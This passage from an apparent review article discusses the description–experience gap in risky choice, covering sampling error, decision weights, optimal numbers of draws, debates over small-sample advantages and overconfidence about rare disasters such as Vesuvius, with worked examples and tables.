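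Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap*, explain that samplers can appear to underweight the true probability of a rare outcome because they see it too seldom, yet may still overweight the frequency they saw. One proposed reason is that samplers are less certain of a frequency than readers are of a stated probability, so their judgments move towards the middle of the scale, which means overweighting a frequency near 0.

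The type of problem may also explain part of the disagreement. Glöckner's and Kellen's groups contributed 56% of the choices between two gambles in the collection. Wulff and colleagues fitted prospect theory separately to problems with one safe option and problems with two gambles. Samplers' weights were about equal to the observed frequencies when one option was safe, but samplers overweighted rare outcomes when both were gambles. Readers overweighted rare outcomes in both types of problem. Wulff and colleagues treat these fits with caution because most of the problems weren't designed for estimating weights.

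The weight people give an option also seems to depend on how they learned about the other one. Tiede and colleagues ran two experiments in which some people read about one option and sampled the other, like a patient comparing a familiar medicine with one described in a leaflet. People who read about both options differed in the usual ways from people who sampled both. But people who read about one and sampled the other weighed the two in the same way and didn't favour either. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people put both options into a common form before comparing them. If so, experience alone doesn't explain the different weights, since the same kind of sample is weighted differently depending on what it is compared with.

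### Changing one thing at a time

The studies above differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to compare the causes. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several of them in one experiment with 198 people. Each gamble was a deck of 40 cards in two colours, and everyone knew how much each colour paid. The groups differed in how they learned the proportions:

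- One group read the percentages.
- One group turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and kept a record of the cards on the screen.
- One group did the same without the record.
- One group had the record but didn't know that they had seen the whole deck.
- One group saw only 18 cards, so the rare colour appeared too often or too seldom.

All participants chose between each gamble and a sure payment equal to its expected value. Across six gambles with a rare outcome, participants who read descriptions made choices consistent with overweighting that outcome 9.35 percentage points more often than the full group who sampled. This is close to Wulff and colleagues' average of 9.7 points.

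When Cubitt and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one respect, the only reliable effect came from samples in which the rare colour appeared too seldom. Switching from percentages to cards, removing the record, and leaving people unsure whether they had seen the whole deck each moved choices in the expected direction, but not reliably. Each group had about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

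Cubitt and colleagues then adjusted the sure payment until they knew roughly how much each gamble was worth to each person, and calculated decision weights from this. A .1 chance of winning had a median weight of .19 among people who read a description, .15 among people who saw the whole deck and had a record, and .07 among people who saw the whole deck without a record.

They conclude that people generally overweight rare outcomes in both conditions once sampling error is removed. This conclusion is least convincing for the group without a record, whose weights for a .1 chance were not reliably different from .1. Memory, or people's awareness that their memory is poor, may therefore matter a little. But removing the record had a reliable effect at only one of the nine probabilities they tested, which could be chance. Hau and colleagues also found almost no effect of records.

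### What a stated probability settles

A yoked description matches the sampler's frequencies but also removes uncertainty about the probabilities. Suppose a sampler has seen eight 4s in ten draws and is comparing the gamble with a sure 3. For the ideal learner described earlier, the probability that the gamble has the higher expected value is only .54. The yoked description is "4 with probability .8", so its reader can calculate that the gamble's expected value is 3.2 and be certain that it is better on average.

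The difference can also work the other way. If the gamble for 32 pays out once in twelve draws, the yoked description gives a probability of .083 and an expected value of 2.67, so the reader can be certain that the sure 3 is better. An ideal learner who starts with a uniform prior would still give the gamble a .65 chance of being better, because one success in so few draws is compatible with a much higher probability.

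Two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, separated this effect from the effect of sampling. Some people sampled for themselves, with a record of their draws on the screen. Others saw the finished record of someone else's draws, and the rest read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. Everyone knew which outcomes were possible, and the analysis left out samples of fewer than five draws.

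About a third of the gap was between people who saw a record of a sample and people who read probabilities. Both groups had the same frequencies and neither had sampled, so the difference must come from the first group having to draw a conclusion from a sample. The rest was between people who sampled and people who only saw the record, but this part wasn't statistically reliable in the analysis of individual choices.

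People also chose an option more often when the draws made it more probable that the option had the higher expected value, whether they had drawn the sample or only seen its record. This probability is calculated from the draws, and the experiments didn't ask participants how sure they felt. When the draws left little doubt about which option was better, people who had drawn or seen the sample chose it more consistently than people who knew the probabilities.

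How much of the gap sampling error explains depends on the problems, because sampling can make the option people would choose if they ignored the rare outcome look better or worse. In one experiment, Hau and colleagues gave some samplers records of their draws, and these people's choices differed from those of people who read descriptions about as much as the other samplers' choices did. This suggests that nearly the whole gap came from the difference between samples and stated probabilities. Some of it was sampling error, because the readers saw the true probabilities instead of the observed frequencies.

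Cubitt and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against this explanation. Knowing that the 40 cards were the whole deck made no reliable difference, but in the choices they used for this comparison, the sure payment always equalled the gamble's expected value, so even exact knowledge of the deck couldn't show that either option was better.

### How well people learn the whole distribution

The final proposal is that the gap depends on what people have learned, not on whether they read it or saw it. *The Experience-Experience Gap* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2025) compared two ways of learning from the same outcomes. Participants saw 30 sacks from each of four treasure chests, and each sack held a gain or loss of up to seven coins. In one task, all the sacks from a chest appeared in a row. In the other, sacks from different chests were mixed, and participants repeatedly chose between two sacks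 and saw what was in both.

Afterwards, participants estimated how often each amount would turn up in 100 more sacks. Their estimates were more accurate when they had seen one chest at a time. On a measure where 0 is perfect and random answers score about .77, the average error was .27, compared with .48 when the chests were mixed.

After seeing one chest at a time, people were more inclined to take the steadier chest when the chests mostly held gains than when they mostly held losses, as people usually are when they choose from descriptions. This pattern reversed after the mixed task. People also preferred chests with a few unusually good sacks to chests with a few unusually bad ones, but only after seeing one chest at a time. Rosenberg and Eldar repeated the experiment with new participants and found the same differences in choices between steadier and more variable chests.

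They explain this by when people convert money into utility. Suppose one chest always gives 2 coins, another gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and utility is the square root of the amount. Someone who remembers the whole distribution can work out that the steady chest has a utility of 1.41 and the variable one an average utility of (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so they choose the steady one. If they remember only that both chests average 2 coins, they will assign both a utility of 1.41 and have no reason to avoid the variable one.

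Rosenberg and Eldar found that people whose estimates benefited more from seeing one chest at a time also showed a larger change in their choices, but the correlation was only .11. The two tasks also differed in more than how well people learned, because people made choices while still learning only in the mixed task. No group read descriptions of the chests, so the connection with the description-experience gap is inferred from the similarity between the two patterns of choice.

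It is also unclear how much this explains in the sampling paradigm, where people usually have only two buttons to learn about. Fox and Hadar's participants were almost perfect at judging the frequencies they had seen, and Hau and colleagues' participants hardly changed their choices when they could see a record of all their draws. If only what people learn mattered, matched samples should lead to the same choices as descriptions, at least for people who learned the frequencies well, but Ungemach, Chater and Stewart found a gap of about 20 points. An experiment could test the proposal by giving people matched samples, checking how well each person had learned the frequencies, and telling half of them that the frequencies were exact.

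## Whether relying on small samples is rational

Someone who draws seven times from each button and then picks the worse one has made a mistake by one standard, but perhaps not by others. Hertwig (2011), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, requires rational people's beliefs about events to be correct on average. Samplers don't meet this standard because small samples often misrepresent rare outcomes or leave them out. Individuals fall further short than the group does, because the frequencies that many samplers observe average out to the true probabilities if everyone fixes the number of draws in advance.

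Hertwig notes that the Haifa samplers chose the option with the higher expected value in only 41% of cases. But the choice rates in that experiment imply that people who read the exact probabilities did so in only 51% of cases, so better information would not have helped much. The options were nearly equal in expected value, and people seem to choose more sensibly when the difference is larger. Hertwig cites a reanalysis of 450 choices between described gambles, in which expected value predicted choices extremely well when one gamble was worth much more than the other.

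The 41% figure also combines three separate questions: whether people were right to stop drawing, whether their choices fit the draws they saw, and whether those draws justified their confidence. A student who sees seven 0s and seven 3s, takes the 3 and feels certain may have stopped at a sensible point and chosen well on the evidence, but still be far too confident.

### How accurate a short search is

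Hertwig and Pleskac used their 1,000 random pairs of gambles to estimate what people lose by stopping early. Someone who always takes the option with the higher sample average finds the better one about 60% of the time with one draw per option, 81% with seven, and 95% with about a hundred. The first seven draws add 31 points to the 50% expected from guessing, and the next ninety or so add 14.

These figures assume a person who draws equally often from both options, remembers every outcome and compares the averages. They also depend on the gambles, whose expected values differed by 15.2 points on average. The table shows the results of the same rule, with seven draws per option, for three of the Haifa problems and one invented problem.

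| Better option | Worse option | Chance of picking the better one | Average cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at .8 | 3 for sure | 58% | 0.2 points |
| 32 at .1 | 3 for sure | 52% | 0.2 points |
| 32 at .025 | 3 at .25 | 22% | 0.05 points |
| 0 for sure | 1 at .99, otherwise −200 | 7% | 1.01 points |

In the Haifa problems, choosing after a short search is little better than tossing a coin, and in some of them much worse, but a mistake lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.2 points. Longer searches don't help much. With a hundred draws per button, the probability of correctly choosing the gamble with a .1 chance of 32 points is still only 55%.

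### Rare large losses

The invented gamble is the hard case for anyone who defends short searches. It almost always pays 1 but occasionally loses 200, so it loses about a point on average. Of people who draw seven times, 93% see only 1s and take it. A person would need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

Hertwig and Pleskac's simulation contains no gambles like this. Its payoffs ranged from 0 to 100, so someone who stopped early could at worst miss a prize. Only about one gamble in fifty had an outcome with a probability of .01 or less. The 81% is therefore a fair guide to choices between moderate gains, but a poor one when a choice could have a very bad outcome.

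In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) discuss the same weakness in people who decide by imagining a few possible outcomes. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, someone who imagines a single spin has an 83% chance of imagining an empty chamber. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops a similar idea, that extreme events may come to mind easily because people use limited time rationally. But imagining extreme outcomes more often only protects people against disasters they know about, and someone who has sampled only 1s doesn't know that −200 is possible.

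### Calculating the best number of draws

Whether someone was right to stop sampling depends on the cost and value of another draw. Ostwald and colleagues calculate this using Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 framework. They simplify the task to a single gamble that a person can play or decline. The person knows the two possible outcomes but not the probability θ of the first, and chooses the number of draws, n, before starting.

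1. The person's starting belief about θ is the beta distribution described earlier, with α and β as the numbers of imaginary draws of the two outcomes.
2. After n real draws, r of which gave the first outcome, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is (α + r)/(α + β + n).
3. The person doesn't know r in advance, so they average the remaining error over every possible r, weighted by its probability. The result is αβ / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)(α + β + n)], which shrinks as n grows.
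4. Each draw costs c, so the total to minimise is this error plus cn.
5. The total is lowest where the error that one more draw removes equals its cost, which gives n = √(αβ / [c(α + β)(α + β + 1)]) − (α + β).

The cost of a draw, c, is measured in units of squared error, so if accuracy becomes ten times as valuable, c falls to a tenth. The table shows the best number of draws, rounded to a whole number, for three starting beliefs.

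| Starting belief | c = .001 | c = .0001 |
|---|---|---|
| No idea (α = β = 1) | 11 | 39 |
| As if from 8 earlier draws, half of each outcome (α = β = 4) | 7 | 39 |
| As if from 20 earlier draws, half of each outcome (α = β = 10) | 0 | 29 |

People who already have a firm belief about θ should draw less, or not at all if the cost of a draw, c, is high. For someone with no idea of θ, seven draws are best when c is about .002. Raising the stakes tenfold would increase the best number from five or six draws per button to about 22. The Basel students responded in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, going from five or six draws to 16 or 17 when their stakes rose that much.

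This doesn't show that the students sampled optimally. Ostwald and colleagues point out that many combinations of beliefs, costs and values lead to the same best number of draws, so almost any sample size is optimal under some combination. They suggest that experimenters could ask participants about some of these inputs, or control them, and infer the others from how much people sample. They also show how to change the measure of value, with an example in which an estimate is worth 1 if it is within .2 of the true probability and 0 otherwise, each draw costs .001, and the best number of draws is 19.

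Both measures reward good estimates, but participants earn money from good choices. If a gamble pays either 4 or 1 and the alternative pays nothing, the gamble is worth playing whatever θ is, so no draws are needed. With c = .001 and no idea of θ, the formula still gives 11 draws.

We can calculate how much one more draw improves the choice. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior is choosing between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 4 or 0, and has seen eight 4s in ten draws. The learner's estimate of the gamble's expected value is then exactly 3. Another 4, which has a probability of .75, would raise the estimate to 3.08, and a 0 would make the learner choose the sure 3. The expected payoff after the draw is therefore .75 × 3.08 + .25 × 3 = 3.06. The draw adds about 0.06 points, or 0.06 cents at the one cent per point that Hertwig and Pleskac paid. At three seconds a draw, a student who kept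 drawing would earn about 70 cents an hour, even though the options look tied and the draw could easily change the choice.

### Making many quick decisions

Vul and colleagues argue that even a single sample can be enough if a person has many decisions to make, because each sample takes time that the person could spend on the next decision. The samples they study are imagined. For example, someone driving to the airport imagines how the traffic might be today, based on everything they know, and takes the bridge or the tunnel, whichever does better in the imagined cases.

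Suppose one of two actions is right with probability p, and every value of p is equally likely. A person who guesses is right 50% of the time, one who goes by a single sample is right 67% of the time, and one who knows p exactly is right 75% of the time. If acting takes ten seconds, imagining a case takes one second, and each correct decision earns $1, an hour's work looks like this:

| Samples per decision | Decisions per hour | Correct | Earnings |
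|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 50% | $180 |
| 1 | 327 | 67% | $218 |
| 3 | 277 | 70% | $194 |
| 7 | 212 | 72% | $153 |

In the table, a person who takes seven samples per decision decides best each time but earns the least overall. Vul and colleagues find that if a person loses as much from a wrong decision as they earn from a right one, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as taking a sample. Letting the person stop as soon as the samples agree hardly changes the average number they should take.

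If people weigh the benefit of more samples against the time they take, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this with 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples behind each prediction from how consistently people picked the more likely outcome, and this estimate correlated .61 with the stakes. The experiments also differed in many other ways, which may explain part of the correlation.

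The argument for small samples applies less directly to the sampling paradigm, although Vul and colleagues see the same trade-off there. Each Haifa student had three problems and couldn't earn more by finishing early, so the time saved was worth only what they did with it afterwards. A mental sample also draws on all of a person's knowledge, while a click on an unknown button adds only one observation. Clicking each button once finds the better of two random gambles 60% of the time, and only because those gambles are usually far apart.

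### Whether small samples make patterns easier to detect

Some psychologists have claimed that small samples can be better than large ones, even if a larger sample would take no extra time, effort or money. The dispute began over detecting correlations, such as noticing that an animal that runs away is more likely to be chased. In *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000), Yaakov Kareev showed that when a correlation is strong (above .5), samples of about five to nine observations are the most likely to make it look stronger than it is. This is roughly how many items people can hold in short-term memory. Kareev proposed that this memory limit may have evolved because it helps people notice strong correlations early.

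Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that small samples also show correlations where none exist. They argued that a correlation in a large sample is always more likely to be real than the same correlation in a small one. Kareev replied in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* that it does not matter whether one calculates such probabilities.

An example with coins shows how both sides can be partly right. Half the coins in a bag land heads 60% of the time, and the other half are fair. A person flips one of them 5 or 10 times and calls it biased if the share of heads reaches a threshold. A hit means calling a biased coin biased, and a false alarm means calling a fair coin biased.

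| Threshold | Flips | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | Coins called biased that are biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 5 | 33.7% | 18.8% | 15 points | 64% |
| 80% heads | 10 | 16.7% | 5.5% | 11 points | 75% |
| 60% heads | 5 | 68.3% | 50.0% | 18 points | 58% |
| 60% heads | 10 | 63.3% | 37.7% | 26 points | 63% |

With the strict threshold, hits minus false alarms is higher after five flips than after ten. Small samples vary more, so they cross a strict threshold more often, and here the extra hits outnumber the extra false alarms. But as Juslin and Olsson object, whichever threshold the person uses, a coin they call biased after ten flips is more likely to be biased than one they call biased after five.

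Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, simulated samples from populations with a correlation of either 0 or .56 and found the same dependence on the threshold. Samples of 5 did better than samples of 10 when the threshold was .8 or .9, and worse when it was .5, .6 or .7.

In *Does Decision Quality (Always) Increase with the Size of Information Samples?*, Fiedler and Kareev (2004) model people as choosing between two options only when the difference in the sample exceeds a threshold. Small samples produce such differences more often, and in their model the gain from extra hits outweighs the loss from extra false alarms over a broad range of conditions. The advantage is clearest when the threshold is high and the true relation is weak to moderate.

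Sorel Cahan answered in *Decision Quality (Always) Increases With the Size of Information Samples* that the advantage of small samples comes from a statistically invalid rule, because someone with more data should accept a smaller difference as convincing. In the coin example, the best threshold for ten flips is six heads, and a person who uses it does better than anyone can with five flips. In *Clarifying the Advantage of Small Samples*, Fiedler and Kareev accepted that their result requires a high threshold that is the same for all sample sizes, and that it applies to choices, not estimates.

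*Small samples do not cause greater accuracy* offers another reading of their experiments. People may stop sampling early when the data are clear, so small samples and correct answers would occur together without one causing the other. The same selection problem affects studies of confidence in which people choose their own sample size.

The dispute therefore gives little support to short searches in the sampling paradigm. Participants must eventually choose a button, however small the difference they have seen, so a small sample doesn't help by getting them over a threshold. Hertwig and Pleskac claim only that small samples make a choice easier, not that they make it more accurate.

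### When it helps to know less

An ideal learner can always ignore a free draw and choose as they would have without it, so the draw can never lower their expected payoff. Limiting search can therefore help only if one of this argument's conditions fails. Draws may take time, a rival may take the better option first, or long sequences may be hard to average.

Relying on small samples can also help when the world changes. Suppose a button pays 4 on 80% of draws for fifty draws and on only 20% after that. Ten draws after the change, someone who averages all the draws will estimate the chance of a 4 at about 70%, while someone who remembers only the last ten will estimate it at about 20%. Leslie Real made a related argument about bumblebees. Nectar comes in patches because other insects have emptied some parts of a field, so a bee that averages over the whole field loses track of where the good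 flowers are. The buttons in the sampling paradigm never change, though, so these advantages can explain why people might have a habit of sampling little, but they don't make that habit useful in the task.

People sometimes prefer not to have information. Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call the conscious choice not to seek or use it "deliberate ignorance". Someone may decline a genetic test for an untreatable disease to avoid distress, and an orchestra may hold auditions behind a screen so that a player's appearance can't sway a jury that doesn't trust itself to correct for the bias.

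Most people who stop after seven draws are probably not choosing deliberate ignorance. They have no reason to dread the eighth draw and may think it isn't worth the trouble. They would come closer to deliberate ignorance if they stopped because they expected more draws to make an easy choice difficult. Hertwig and Pleskac found that choices felt harder after longer searches, but their experiment doesn't show whether people foresee this.

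### Whether the choice fits the sample

A person can choose sensibly even when their sample is misleading. Someone who has seen seven 0s on one button and seven 3s on the other has good reason to choose the second, even if the first has the higher expected value.

Hertwig points out that accurate beliefs about probabilities may matter less than the rule people use to choose. People who use the natural-mean heuristic maximise expected value given their samples, without working out any probabilities. People who compare only the best outcomes they have seen ignore how often those outcomes occur, so even a perfect sample would not make them maximise expected value. People who rely mainly on recent draws waste much of a long search.

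Counting rounds is harder to judge. In the earlier example, where the gamble paid 32 once in ten draws, counting rounds favours the sure 3 although the gamble has the higher average. But the final choice pays out only one draw, and the 3 will probably beat the gamble on that draw. Whether taking the 3 is a mistake therefore depends on whether the person cares about the likely result of one play or about expected value, which is the average over many plays.

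### Whether the confidence fits the evidence

People who were right to stop sampling, and who chose in line with their sample, may still be too sure of their choice. One of Hertwig's interpretations of short searches is that people are "naïve intuitive statisticians", an idea from Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin. On this view, people record what they see very accurately but don't allow for how a sample can mislead them. They would then trust small samples too much.

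How much confidence seven draws justify depends on the kind of problem. Someone who draws seven times from each option and picks the one with the higher average would be right 81% of the time on Hertwig and Pleskac's random gambles, but only 58% of the time on the choice between a .8 chance of 4 and a sure 3. A participant who doesn't know how the experimenter picked the problems can't tell which level of confidence is justified.

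Confidence is most likely to be misplaced when disasters are rare, because a short run of good outcomes is reassuring but gives almost no evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a button carries a 1% risk of losing 200 on each draw, and otherwise it carries no such risk. After seven safe draws, the probability that the button is risky is still .99⁷ / (.99⁷ + 1) = 48%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 300 safe draws.

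Hertwig uses the example of Mount Vesuvius. At least three million people live in the area that an eruption destroyed in the Bronze Age, and most have resisted the authorities' efforts to move them, despite considerable incentives. In their experience, the volcano is quiet. If such eruptions happened once every 2,000 years on average, more than 97% of fifty-year periods would pass without one, so half a century of quiet should barely change a resident's estimate of the danger.
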